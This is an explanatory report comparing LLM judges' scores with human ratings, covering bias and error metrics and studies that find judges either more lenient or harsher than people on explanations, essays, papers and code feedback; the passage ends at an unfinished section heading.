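# Optimism bias in LLM judges: how far their scores exceed human ratings of fluent, well-structured text

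## How a judge's scores are compared with human ratings

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or compares texts, usually against written criteria in its prompt. Developers and researchers use LLM judges to grade chatbot answers, student essays and explanations produced by other AI systems, mostly because human grading is slow and expensive. A judge can replace human graders only if its scores mean roughly the same as theirs. Several research groups have found that judges give higher scores than human raters do to the same texts. This gap is usually called optimism bias, or leniency, and a common explanation is that language models give fluent, well-organised prose higher scores than it deserves. Other researchers have found that judges score well below human raters.

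### What a judge does

The judge receives the text, often the question it answers, and a rubric, which lists criteria with a scale and may describe what each band of the scale means. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a fairly typical example in *Understanding LLM Evaluator Behavior*. They had five models grade short explanations of why some categories of merchant are riskier than others for a payment network. They told each model to act as a payments-risk expert, to give marks from 0 to 10 for accuracy, rationale quality, consistency, completeness and practical applicability, and to justify each mark in writing. For accuracy, 0–3 meant incorrect, 7–8 mostly correct and 9–10 fully aligned with known risk behaviour. Because a language model can return a different score each time it runs, they had every judge score the same material ten times and took the mean.

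Each of those criteria is a quality dimension, one aspect of a text that gets its own score. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses another set to evaluate a system that answers questions about the inner components of neural networks. People and two LLM judges rated the system's explanations from 1 to 5 on comprehensibility, faithfulness, correctness, usefulness, specificity, trustworthiness and coherence. Form (how the text reads, such as comprehensibility and coherence) is worth keeping separate from substance (what it says, such as correctness and faithfulness), because an average over all seven dimensions can hide a judge that scores form generously and substance strictly.

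### Scoring one text or choosing between two

A judge can score a single text on a scale (pointwise scoring) or pick the better of two texts (pairwise comparison). *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes prompts for both methods. The prompts list the same considerations, including helpfulness, accuracy, depth and level of detail. The judge gives a rating from 1 to 10 in pointwise scoring, and chooses one answer or a tie in pairwise comparison.

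Each format has drawbacks. In pairwise comparison, the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, so ten systems make 45 pairs. Pointwise scores may miss small differences between two good answers, and Zheng and colleagues expected them to fluctuate more when the judge model changes. But Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, found pairwise verdicts easier to manipulate. When they added superficial features that the judge favoured, the preference flipped in about 35% of pairwise cases, compared with 9% for pointwise scores.

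For the question of generosity, only pointwise scores will do. Suppose a judge adds the same amount *b* to whatever a human would have given. For two texts, X and Y, the difference between its scores is

(H_X + b) − (H_Y + b) = H_X − H_Y

and *b* has vanished. The judge picks the same winner whether it is three points too kind or three points too harsh. That is harmless if someone only wants to know which of two chatbots is better. It matters a good deal for a pass mark, and *RealMath-Eval* (2026), a study of judges that grade students' mathematics, accordingly lists rubric-based grading and educational feedback among the uses that need calibrated absolute scores.

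This is also why the best-known figure in the field has no bearing on optimism bias. The 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues made LLM judging common by reporting that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time. They collected about 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on answers that six models had given to 80 two-part questions. On the first part of each question, and leaving out ties, GPT-4 matched the human choice in 85% of cases, while two humans matched each other in 81%. With ties included the figures drop to 66% and 63%. The researchers did test GPT-4's 1–10 ratings as well, but they converted those ratings into pairwise choices before computing agreement. A GPT-4 that rated every answer two points above the human level would have earned the same 85%, so long as it had room left on the scale. (The paper also contains an early test of whether padded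 answers fool a judge, which bears on the cause of the bias and not on its size.)

### Bias, error and correlation

Given pointwise scores from both sides, the comparison needs only simple arithmetic. The notation here follows Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*. For text *i*, let Hᵢ be the average score from the human raters and Jᵢ the judge's score, averaged over repeated runs if there are any. With N texts,

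Signed bias = (1/N) Σ (Jᵢ − Hᵢ)

Mean absolute error = (1/N) Σ |Jᵢ − Hᵢ|

Signed bias, or the offset, is positive when the judge scores higher than the humans on average and negative when it scores lower. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the signed bias but not in the mean absolute error, so the mean absolute error is always at least as large as the size of the bias. The two are equal only when all the errors are in the same direction.

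Bias and mean absolute error together show how much of a judge's error comes from over-scoring. One of Tiwari's judges, the small open model LLaMA-3-8B, had a bias of +23.04 and a mean absolute error of 27.71 on a 0–100 scale. These figures imply an average of about 25.4 points of over-scoring and 2.3 points of under-scoring per text, so over-scoring made up more than nine-tenths of the error.

Correlation measures something else, namely whether the judge's scores rise and fall with the human ones. Pearson's version is

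r = Σ (Hᵢ − H̄)(Jᵢ − J̄) / √[ Σ (Hᵢ − H̄)² · Σ (Jᵢ − J̄)² ]

where H̄ and J̄ are the two averages. It runs from −1 to 1. Spearman's version applies the same formula to ranks instead of scores. Because the formula subtracts each side's own average at the start, any constant that the judge adds drops out before the calculation gets going.

An invented example may help. Five texts get scores on a 1–10 scale from a human panel and from three imaginary judges.

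| | Human panel | Judge that adds one | Judge that scrambles | Judge that compresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 1 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Text B | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Text C | 5 | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| Text D | 7 | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| Text E | 9 | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Signed bias | | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean absolute error | | 1 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| Pearson correlation | | 1.0 | −0.6 | 1.0 |

The judge that adds one scores every text too high, yet its scores correlate perfectly with the panel's. The scrambling judge has no bias but is useless, since it ranks the second-best text last. The compressing judge has no bias and a perfect correlation, but it scores four of the five texts wrong, and only the mean absolute error shows this.

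With real judges, too, correlation with human ratings doesn't show how closely the scores match. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models on 1,994 answers that three people had also graded. Thirty-six models reached a correlation of at least 0.80 with the human average, but nine of those fell short on a stricter test based on Cohen's kappa, which measures how often two raters give the same score beyond what chance would produce. Kappa drops when a judge consistently scores too high or too low, but it also drops with random error, so a low kappa doesn't show whether the judge was too generous. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), twelve judges scored 977 student essays in Portuguese. Their correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56, yet their average scores differed by as much as 219 points on a 0–1000 scale.

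### Comparing offsets across scales

Studies use different scales, so raw offsets are not comparable. The fix is to divide the offset by the distance between the lowest and highest possible score:

Share of range = signed bias / (maximum score − minimum score)

The divisor is the scale's range, which is 4 on a 1–5 scale, 9 on a 1–10 scale and 100 on a 0–100 scale. Similar gaps in points can therefore be very different shares of the range. One judge in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* scored 0.59 points above the human average on a 1–5 scale, which is 15% of the range. The judges of Wang and colleagues scored 0.46 points above the human average on a 0–10 scale, which is under 5%.

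The conversion ignores how much of the scale people actually use, and an offset of 10% is a bigger distortion if human scores are all close together. Some researchers therefore also divide by the standard deviation of the human scores, roughly the typical distance of a score from the average. This can make the same gap look much larger. Sunkavalli reports a 133-point gap between two versions of the same model as both 13% of the range and 0.74 of a human standard deviation.

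The top of the rating scale also limits how far a judge's scores can exceed human ratings. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability*, human raters gave one of the two systems an average of 4.01 out of 5. A judge's average could be at most 0.99 points higher, about a quarter of the range, but could be three times as far below. Offsets measured on highly rated texts are therefore likely to understate how far a judge's scores would exceed human ratings if the scale left more room.

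### Effects long known in human raters

These problems predate language models. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, trace the vocabulary to the early twentieth century, when psychologists were studying how people rate one another. Edward Thorndike described the halo effect in 1920. The terms "lenient", for raters who mark high, and "severe", for those who mark low, seem to date from 1929 and 1931 respectively. *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement* (2003) catalogues effects from three-quarters of a century of research. Many-facet Rasch measurement uses a statistical model to estimate a rater's severity separately from the quality of the work, and Sunkavalli applies it to LLM judges.

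Severity and leniency are the negative and positive offsets defined above. Eckes (2017), in *Rater effects*, says they are generally considered the most pervasive and damaging effects in human rating. In the older literature, many researchers called raters lenient when their average score was above the midpoint of the scale, a standard that would wrongly label a judge lenient for giving good essays good marks. This report always compares a judge's scores with human scores on the same texts.

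Halo occurs when a rater's overall impression affects the scores for separate dimensions. For instance, a judge may give an answer a higher score for correctness because it reads well. Halo is hard to prove from scores alone, since good writers tend to be good at several things and their scores will correlate anyway. Saal and colleagues cite the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who distinguish a weak form of halo from a strong one. In the weak form, the general impression affects ratings only where the evidence is ambiguous. The strong form, which only an experiment can demonstrate, changes the rating of aspects that the rater had enough information to assess independently.

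The third judge in the table shows scale compression, scoring weak texts too high and strong ones too low. This is related to what the older literature calls central tendency, in which raters avoid both ends of the scale. A single offset can mislead when scores are compressed, because the judge's errors may run in opposite directions for weak and strong texts. Random error in the human scores is also easy to mistake for compression. The texts with the lowest human scores will include some that were scored too low by chance, so even a perfectly calibrated judge will score that group higher than the humans did.

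### A reference, not the truth

All of these measures use the human score as the reference, but that score may itself be wrong. Definitions of leniency based on a rater's distance from true performance assume a score to which, as Saal and colleagues put it, "mortal psychologists must remain forever blind". *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) points out that people have biases too, so a gap between judge and human may sometimes count in the judge's favour. Correcting a judge with an anchor set, a small sample that both humans and the judge have scored, moves its scores towards those of the particular humans who rated the sample.

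Human ratings are much more reliable in some studies than in others. The nine annotators in Tiwari's study were nearly interchangeable, with an average correlation of 0.967 between any two of them. The nine evaluators who rated each system in *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* gave the same score only about 32% of the time on a five-point scale. Errors in the human ratings affect some conclusions more than others. If the human marks are all 50 points too low, every judge looks 50 points more generous than it should, but the gaps between judges do not change. For this reason, Sunkavalli, who had no information on who graded the Portuguese essays, uses the human score only to set the zero point of the scale.

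### Three positions

Some researchers conclude that LLM judges are too generous. Wang and colleagues and Tiwari both report positive overall offsets, meaning that the judges' scores were higher overall than the human ratings. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* also reports a positive overall offset, which it links to a known tendency of judges to favour fluent, well-structured responses.

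An opposing view is that whether judges score above or below humans depends on the model and the task. Sunkavalli found that eleven of twelve judges scored the Portuguese essays below the human reference, most by a wide margin.

A less strict view is that judges score generously but still rank texts in the same order as people do, so their comparisons are sound even where their absolute scores are not. In support, *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that people and judges score the same quality dimensions highest and lowest, but this does not show that they rank texts in the same order.

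## The case that LLM judges score too generously

Researchers who hold this view think LLM judges are systematically generous. They expect a judge to score most kinds of text higher than human raters do, and to be similarly lenient when it only accepts or rejects. They worry most about poor work, because spotting it is a large part of a grader's job. Names for this tendency include optimism bias, leniency and agreeableness bias.

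### Two recent judges and nine human raters

*Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* uses the phrase "optimism bias". The paper studies a system that explains the inner parts of neural networks. Users can ask, for example, which parts respond to smiling faces and how to strengthen that response. The system was tested on two small image networks, a variational autoencoder (VAE) that encodes and regenerates pictures of faces and a convolutional neural network (CNN) that sorts photographs into ten classes such as dogs and trucks. For each question, the system looked up stored statistics about the network, and Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, used them to write an explanation.

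Nine people rated the explanations for each network, in 315 evaluations for the VAE and 297 for the CNN. The paper reports 15 raters in total, so at least three must have rated both. Claude-Opus and GPT-5.1 rated the system on the same seven dimensions and 1-to-5 scale. The average scores were as follows.

| Quality dimension | VAE: people | VAE: Claude-Opus | VAE: GPT-5.1 | CNN: people | CNN: Claude-Opus | CNN: GPT-5.1 |
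|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensibility | 4.01 | 4.46 | 4.77 | 4.07 | 4.51 | 4.69 |
| Faithfulness | 4.03 | 4.74 | 3.94 | 4.06 | 4.68 | 4.03 |
| Correctness | 4.05 | 4.57 | 3.86 | 4.05 | 4.49 | 3.91 |
| Usefulness | 3.82 | 4.31 | 3.94 | 3.92 | 4.37 | 4.11 |
| Specificity | 4.14 | 4.60 | 4.40 | 4.13 | 4.54 | 4.31 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.90 | 4.60 | 3.89 | 3.97 | 4.57 | 3.94 |
| Coherence | 4.16 | 4.91 | 4.94 | 4.13 | 4.49 | 4.89 |
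| Overall | 4.01 | 4.60 | 4.25 | 4.05 | 4.52 | 4.27 |
| Offset from people | | +0.59 | +0.24 | | +0.47 | +0.22 |

Both judges scored above the panel overall. Claude-Opus scored 0.36 to 0.75 points higher on every dimension for both networks. GPT-5.1 scored higher in eight of the fourteen comparisons, by up to 0.78 points, and lower in the other six, by at most 0.19.

The scale's maximum may have limited some of these gaps. Judges could exceed the human rating for the coherence of the VAE explanations by at most 0.84 points, and Claude-Opus exceeded it by 0.75 and GPT-5.1 by 0.78. Self-preference, a judge's tendency to overrate text from its own model family, is unlikely to have caused these gaps, since a model from a different developer wrote the explanations.

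The researchers attribute the gap to a preference among LLM judges for fluent, well-structured responses, citing the 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues. This is an inference from other work, as the researchers did not vary how fluent an explanation was while keeping its content the same. The researchers also argue that judges and people rank the dimensions in the same order, with both scoring coherence and comprehensibility highest, and usefulness and trustworthiness lower. That claim rests on seven averages for each network.

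The human ratings also have a weakness. The nine raters agreed so little about individual explanations that even their average ratings had a reliability of only 0.38 for the VAE and 0.35 for the CNN, where 1 would be perfect. Random disagreement mostly cancels out over some 300 evaluations, so it has little effect on the overall offsets. The small panel is a bigger problem, because two or three unusually strict raters could noticeably lower the human average.

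### Poor texts and bunched scores

People rated those explanations about 4 out of 5, so the comparison shows little about how judges score bad work. Tiwari provides evidence on that, using 100 questions he wrote, twenty each on factual knowledge, instruction following, mathematics, reasoning and writing. The 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 answered every question once at each of three temperature settings, which control how often a model picks less likely words. Nine annotators scored the 300 answers from 0 to 100. Two small open models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored them with a rubric that covered correctness, instruction following, completeness, clarity and writing constraints and described five bands of the scale.

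LLaMA-3-8B scored the answers 23.04 points higher than the annotators did on average (95% confidence interval 20.30 to 25.72), and Qwen2.5-7B scored them 9.54 points higher (7.04 to 12.00). Tiwari bootstrapped the intervals by drawing 300 answers at random from the original 300, allowing repeats, and recomputing the bias, 5,000 times. The intervals therefore account for chance variation in GPT-2's answers but not for the choice of annotators, although these nine agreed almost perfectly.

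Each judge scored every answer three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%, so averaging more runs would not have corrected the error.

Over-scoring made up more than nine-tenths of LLaMA-3-8B's error, as the previous section showed, and roughly three-quarters of Qwen2.5-7B's. Qwen2.5-7B had a mean absolute error of 18.64, which together with its bias implies about 14.1 points of over-scoring and 4.6 of under-scoring per answer. LLaMA-3-8B did worst on mathematics, where it missed the human score by 36 points on average. Most of that must have been over-scoring, because it under-scored so little across the whole set. Answer length explains little of this, since its correlation with score was 0.09 for LLaMA-3-8B and −0.11 for Qwen2.5-7B.

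A bias of 23 points is very large, but the test conditions made a positive bias almost certain. The answers came from the smallest version of GPT-2, a model from 2019, and half of them were no longer than 77 characters. When most texts deserve low scores, a judge has far more room to err upwards than downwards. A judge that merely pulls scores towards the middle of the scale would look generous on this set even if its errors cancelled out on a more varied one. Both judges were small enough to run on a personal computer and came out in 2024, about two years before the study. Tiwari's result is good evidence that small judges of that generation overrate bad answers, but it is not an estimate of the bias in judges generally.

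Compression is easier to see in ratings of research papers. In *GUIDE*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) built a system that gives advice on research ideas and tested it on 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a large machine-learning conference. A language model received summaries of each paper's abstract, claimed contributions, method and experimental set-up, along with similar summaries of related earlier papers. It then wrote an assessment of the paper's novelty, significance and soundness. A small classifier used this assessment, the abstract and the contributions to rate the paper from 1 to 10.

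Human reviewers gave an average of 5.13. The average was 6.40 with GPT-4o-mini writing the assessments, 6.17 with QwQ-32B and 6.04 with DeepSeek-R1. With GUIDE-7B, which Liu and colleagues had trained to bring its assessments closer to those of human reviewers, it was 5.81, still 0.68 points above the human average. They too call this optimism bias, and report that models without such training mostly offered general praise and rarely anything neutral or critical. In one example, a human reviewer saw little technical novelty in a paper on using language models with sensor data, and the human rating was 3.5. The model's assessment praised the paper's "novel integration" of existing tools, and the resulting rating was 5.8. When the prompt included guidelines on novelty, the rating fell to 4.9.

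The models' ratings also varied much less than the human ones, with variances between 0.10 and 0.26, compared with 1.46 for people. GPT-4o-mini's ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, so nearly all of them must have fallen between roughly 5.8 and 7. It would then rate a paper that reviewers put at 3 about three points too high, and one they put at 8 too low. Its average excess of 1.27 points therefore combines large overestimates for weak papers with some underestimates for the best ones.

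Two features of the design complicate the comparison. A classifier, not the language models, produced the ratings, so it may account for some of the surplus that all the models share. The differences between the models are more informative, since they presumably come from the written assessments. The models also saw only summaries, largely of what the papers' authors claimed, whereas conference reviewers have the full manuscript. The summaries may not have shown some of the flaws that lowered the human scores.

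Liu and colleagues also ran a test with mixed results. They used the reviewing component of AI Scientist, an automated research system from 2024, which processes the whole paper and decides whether to accept it. The conference accepted about 32% of submissions. The component accepted 85.4% with DeepSeek-R1 and 69.2% with QwQ-32B, which supports the case for generosity. But it accepted only 17.1% with GPT-4.1-nano, and GPT-4o-mini tended to reject everything, so the team left it out. GPT-4o-mini had given the highest average rating in a different set-up, so its apparent generosity there was not a fixed property of the model.

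### Leniency in yes-or-no verdicts

Many LLM judges only decide whether an answer is right or a piece of advice is valid, without giving a score. For these judges, leniency means accepting things that people would reject. Researchers can measure it separately for good and bad texts, which an average score does not allow.

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) proposed an early mathematical description of this generosity. Its judges are now obsolete, but the description is still useful. Nine language models answered 400 trivia questions, and eleven judges, from the 2-billion-parameter Gemma to GPT-4 Turbo, marked each answer "correct" or "incorrect" against a list of reference answers. Several models, including GPT-4 Turbo, both took the test and marked it. The researchers chose an easy task so that human disagreement would not obscure the results. In a trial with three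 human markers, individual markers matched the majority verdict 98.5% of the time.

They assumed that a judge assesses an answer properly with probability P_c. In the remaining cases it ignores the answer's quality and in effect flips a weighted coin, which comes up "correct" with probability P₊. They call P₊ the leniency bias. Let A be the share of right answers that the judge accepts and R the share of wrong answers that it rejects. A right answer gets through either because the judge assessed it properly or because the coin came up "correct". A wrong answer fails either because the judge assessed it properly or because the coin came up "incorrect". So

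A = P_c + (1 − P_c) · P₊

R = P_c + (1 − P_c) · (1 − P₊)

Adding the two lines gives A + R = 1 + P_c, and from there

P_c = A + R − 1

P₊ = (1 − R) / (1 − P_c)

A judge that accepts 95% of right answers and rejects 85% of wrong ones has a P_c of 0.80 and a P₊ of 0.15 / 0.20, or 0.75. This means it guesses in a fifth of cases, and when it guesses, it marks the answer correct three times out of four.

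Ten of the eleven judges had a P₊ above 0.5, including GPT-4 (0.69), Llama-3 70B (0.90) and Llama-2 70B (0.99). The exception was JudgeLM, a model trained specifically to judge, at 0.19. Thakur and colleagues concluded that LLM judges tend to give a positive verdict when in doubt.

That does not quite mean that the judges inflated the overall results. If people mark a share s of the answers as correct, the model implies that the judge's share will be higher by

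(1 − P_c) · (P₊ − s)

so the dividing line is s and not 0.5. People marked about 70% of the trivia answers correct, averaged over the nine models that took the test. GPT-4's P₊ of 0.69 is almost exactly that, and the formula predicts next to no inflation. The actual marks bear this out. GPT-4 passed 68.6% of the answers, slightly fewer than people did, and was stricter than people on seven of the nine test-takers. Llama-3 70B passed 72.4%, very close to what the formula predicts.

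Still, the marks themselves support the case for generosity, since ten of the eleven judges passed more answers than people did. Llama-2 7B was the most lenient, with a surplus of 15 percentage points. JudgeLM's surplus was 4.8 points, which is hard to reconcile with its P₊ of 0.19, so the coin-flip model evidently describes some of the weaker judges badly.

The judges missed some kinds of wrong answer far more often than others. Thakur and colleagues classified answers from one of the weaker test-takers by what was wrong with them. GPT-4 caught 98.3% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing, and Llama-3 70B caught 96.6%. They caught only 33.9% and 23.3%, respectively, of the answers that were too vague, such as "December" where the reference was "December 20", though human markers were explicitly told to fail such answers. The judges were lenient about answers that were nearly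 right, which a teacher might well call a difference in standards rather than an inability to mark.

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025), a later study of a harder task, found much more serious leniency. The team started with 366 faulty Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. Fourteen language models wrote feedback on every program, and the same fourteen then judged each piece of feedback as valid or invalid. Feedback was invalid if it made an incorrect suggestion or referred to code that was not in the student's program. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models, and the team estimates that labelling the feedback from five of them took about 200 hours. The judges received a detailed prompt with a worked example and instructions to find the student's mistakes first, compare the program with a corrected version, and only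 then assess each line of feedback.

Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback, but they typically rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. More than a quarter of the invalid items were accepted by all fourteen judges, and only 2% were rejected by all fourteen. Jain and colleagues call this agreeableness bias. In the coin-flip model, a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% has a P_c of 0.21 and a P₊ of 0.95, meaning it properly assesses about a fifth of the feedback and accepts nearly all the rest.

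Accuracy barely reflects this, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge with those same two rates is right 90.7% of the time, while a program that accepted everything would be right 92.5% of the time. Gemini 2.5-Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback, more than any other judge, but it also accepted the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%. Its accuracy would therefore be only about 82%, and anyone choosing a judge by accuracy alone would pass it over.

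The same arithmetic shows that a small average offset on mostly good material doesn't guarantee a small one on bad material. With 7.5% of the feedback invalid, the judge that accepts 96% of the valid items and 75% of the invalid ones passes 94.4% overall, only 1.9 points more than the human experts did. If half the feedback were invalid, a judge with the same rates would pass 85.5% where people would pass 50%, an offset of more than 35 points. This dependence on the quality of the material is perhaps the best argument that LLM judges score too generously, and it also helps explain why Tiwari's answers from GPT-2 produced such a large bias.

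The Singapore data also include some estimates that were too harsh. People judged 92.8% of the feedback from one model, Qwen Coder Plus, to be valid, while the fourteen LLM judges' estimates ranged from 75.2% to 97.6%. The lowest estimate was 17.6 points too low, the largest error any judge made on the six labelled models. The highest was only 4.8 points too high, although it could not have been more than 7.2 points too high because the maximum is 100%. Jain and colleagues nevertheless report that the judges' estimates lean upwards overall. They studied a single task with models from 2025 and earlier, and they leave it to future work to establish whether the rates hold elsewhere.

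### The offsets as shares of the scale

Dividing each offset by the range of its scale makes these results comparable. For yes-or-no verdicts, the offset is the difference in the percentage accepted. The table also includes the merchant-risk study by Wang and colleagues, whose five judges scored 0.46 points above people on average.

| Texts and scale | Judge | Offset | Share of range |
|---|---|---|---|
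| Explanations of the VAE (1–5) | Claude-Opus | +0.59 | +14.8% |
| | GPT-5.1 | +0.24 | +6.0% |
| Explanations of the CNN (1–5) | Claude-Opus | +0.47 | +11.8% |
| | GPT-5.1 | +0.22 | +5.5% |
| Explanations of merchant risk (0–10) | Average of five judges | +0.46 | +4.6% |
| Answers by GPT-2 (0–100) | LLaMA-3-8B | +23.04 | +23.0% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | +9.54 | +9.5% |
| Research papers (1–10) | GPT-4o-mini | +1.27 | +14.1% |
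| | QwQ-32B | +1.04 | +11.6% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | +0.91 | +10.1% |
| | GUIDE-7B | +0.68 | +7.6% |
| Trivia answers (% accepted) | Llama-2 7B, the most lenient | +15.2 | +15.2% |
| | Llama-3 70B | +2.7 | +2.7% |
| | GPT-4 | −1.2 | −1.2% |
| Code feedback by Qwen Coder Plus (% accepted) | Most generous of 14 judges | +4.8 | +4.8% |
| | Harshest of 14 judges | −17.6 | −17.6% |

Most of the positive offsets are between about 5% and 15% of the scoring range, or roughly half a point to a point and a third on a scale from 1 to 10. Their average would not be the offset of a typical judge, because the researchers chose different judges for different texts. The largest offset, for instance, came from a small judge scoring very weak answers, and we can't tell from the figures how much of it was due to the judge and how much to the answers.

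## The case that LLM judges are often harsher than people

Other researchers find no general optimism bias. They find that LLM judges give many human-written texts, especially student essays, much lower scores than human graders do. Some of their samples are far larger than those in the studies that found optimism, because education researchers can reuse thousands of essays that people have already graded.

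### Twelve judges and 2,377 student essays

The most thorough evidence is the audit that Sunkavalli released in August 2026. Sunkavalli pre-registered the hypotheses and analysis rules before collecting any scores, which makes it harder to pick out a striking result afterwards. The judges were six Claude models from Anthropic, three Nova models from Amazon, two Llama models from Meta and one Qwen model. Each judge scored every essay three times, and Sunkavalli averaged the three scores.

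The 977 Portuguese essays were practice pieces for ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, that students sent to public correction websites. ENEM awards up to 200 points for each of five competencies, so the total runs from 0 to 1000. The 1,400 English essays came from ASAP, a public collection from a 2012 competition, with 350 essays from each of four sets. Two trained raters had scored every English essay independently. Only eleven judges scored the English essays, because the provider cut off access to Claude Sonnet 4 partway through the study.

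| Judge | Portuguese essays (points out of 1000) | English essays (average share of range) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | −19.1% |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | −11.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | −21.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | −55 | −16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | −21.7% |
| Nova Pro | −63 | −16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | −17.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | −31.4% |
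| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | −17.8% |
| Nova Lite | −148 | −21.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | −18.4% |

On the Portuguese essays, the average judge scored 88 points below the human reference, or about 9% of the range. On the English essays, the average judge scored below the trained raters by about 19% of the range, and no judge scored above them on any of the four sets. The 44 offsets ranged from −1.1% (Qwen3-32B on one set) to −42.3% (Claude Haiku 4.5 on another). The two human raters never differed by more than 1% of the range on average.

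Gaps this large would matter a great deal in an exam. For one English set, Sunkavalli put the pass mark at 4 out of 6 and counted a fail as wrong if the second human rater had passed the essay. The median judge wrongly failed 66% of all the essays, the best judge 11%, and the worst 86%. The first human rater wrongly failed 4%.

The English results are the audit's stronger evidence, because the raters were trained and Sunkavalli could check their scores against each other. The graders of the Portuguese essays are unknown. If the correction websites scored those essays 90 points too high, half of the twelve judges would be lenient.

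Part of each offset also comes from the prompt. Sunkavalli had eleven of the judges give some of the Portuguese essays a single overall mark instead of five separate ones, which moved some judges' scores by as much as 0.79 of a human standard deviation, roughly 140 points. Rewording the English rubric considerably changed the judges' order of severity, although rewording the Portuguese one barely changed it. The judges also had to answer in at most 100 tokens (words or parts of words), which left no room to reason about an essay before scoring it. One judge's offset even changed direction between the two collections. Llama 3.3 70B was the only lenient judge in Portuguese but scored 19% below the raters in English.

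### Compression and regression to the mean

Sunkavalli sorted the Portuguese essays into fifths by their human marks. On average, the judges scored the weakest fifth 62 points above the human mark and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Taken at face value, this means the judges' scores were compressed into a much narrower range than the human marks.

Some of the apparent compression comes from random error in the human marks, which can produce the same pattern through regression to the mean. Essays reach the top fifth of the human marks partly on merit and partly through luck, such as a rater in a good mood. A judge that scores them without that luck will give them lower marks.

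The size of the effect depends on the reliability of the human marks, ρ, which is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between essays. Suppose a judge always gives exactly the mark an essay deserves. For essays with human mark H, its average gap from the human mark is approximately

−(1 − ρ)(H − H̄)

where H̄ is the average human mark. The gap is negative for highly marked essays and positive for poorly marked ones, even though this judge has made no mistakes.

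By a rough calculation, errors in the human marks could explain about half of the apparent compression. The human marks in the Portuguese sample had a standard deviation of about 180 points. If they followed a bell curve, the top and bottom fifths would average about 250 points above and below the mean. The reliability of these marks is unknown, but the paired English raters correlated at between 0.62 and 0.77, so 0.7 is a reasonable guess. A perfect judge would then look 75 points too generous to the weakest fifth and 75 points too harsh to the strongest. That is a difference of 150 points between the two groups, compared with 278 in the audit.

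To avoid this problem, Sunkavalli grouped the English essays by the first rater's score and then measured each judge's gap from the *second* rater's score. Luck with the first rater doesn't carry over to the second, so a perfectly calibrated judge would show the same gap in every group.

On two of the four sets, all eleven judges showed compression, with median slopes of −0.72 points on a 5-point range and −3.28 on a 12-point range. A third set showed no compression. On the fourth, made up of long narratives, the pattern reversed (a median slope of +2.04 on a 25-point range), and the judges were harshest on the weakest stories. Compression therefore occurs in some kinds of essay, but the Portuguese figures of +62 and −216 are best read as upper limits.

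### Speeches by GPT-2

If LLM judges generally compressed their scores, they would overrate anything near the bottom of the scale, including very weak machine text. Tiwari's two small judges did overrate GPT-2's answers, but there is a direct counterexample that also involves GPT-2.

*Debatable Intelligence* (2025), by researchers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and IBM Research, tested 23 models as judges of debate speeches. The 631 speeches came from an earlier project in which 15 people had rated each one from 1 to 5. Of these, 152 were transcripts of recorded speeches by expert debaters. The other 479 included speeches generated entirely by GPT-2 and speeches that a program had assembled from people's arguments. The models followed the same instructions as the human raters and gave each speech one overall score.

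The stronger judges, roughly those with more than 7 billion parameters, ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores. Qwen-72B, one of the best, agreed with individual human raters at least as well as those raters agreed with one another. It gave the human debaters about 4 on average, as people did, but it gave GPT-2's speeches about 1.5, almost two points less than people did.

An offset of almost −2 on a 1–5 scale is close to half the range and about twice the size of the largest positive offset in Tiwari's study. Qwen-72B also spread scores out rather than compressing them, putting two and a half points between the expert debaters and GPT-2 where people put only about half a point. Other strong judges showed similar patterns, and the gap was smaller for some speeches that reused human arguments.

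The researchers suggest that strong judges are more decisive and so exaggerate the distance between good and bad. They also point out that averaging 15 human ratings smooths out extreme opinions. This explains why individual speeches rarely get very low human scores, but it can't explain the two-point gap between the averages for a whole group of speeches, because smoothing doesn't change a group's average.

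The two studies may have scored GPT-2's text so differently partly because they used different judges. Tiwari used models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, while the harsh judges of the speeches were mostly larger. The human ratings probably matter too. The debate raters gave GPT-2's speeches almost 3.5 out of 5, which is fairly generous for a 2019 model and leaves plenty of room for a judge to score lower. Neither study varied these factors separately. Still, *Debatable Intelligence* gives some reason to doubt that fluency is enough to win a high score. The researchers in that study thought GPT-2's speeches might flow better than the stitched-together ones while arguing less well, but the judges scored them very low.

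### Harshest on grammar and conventions

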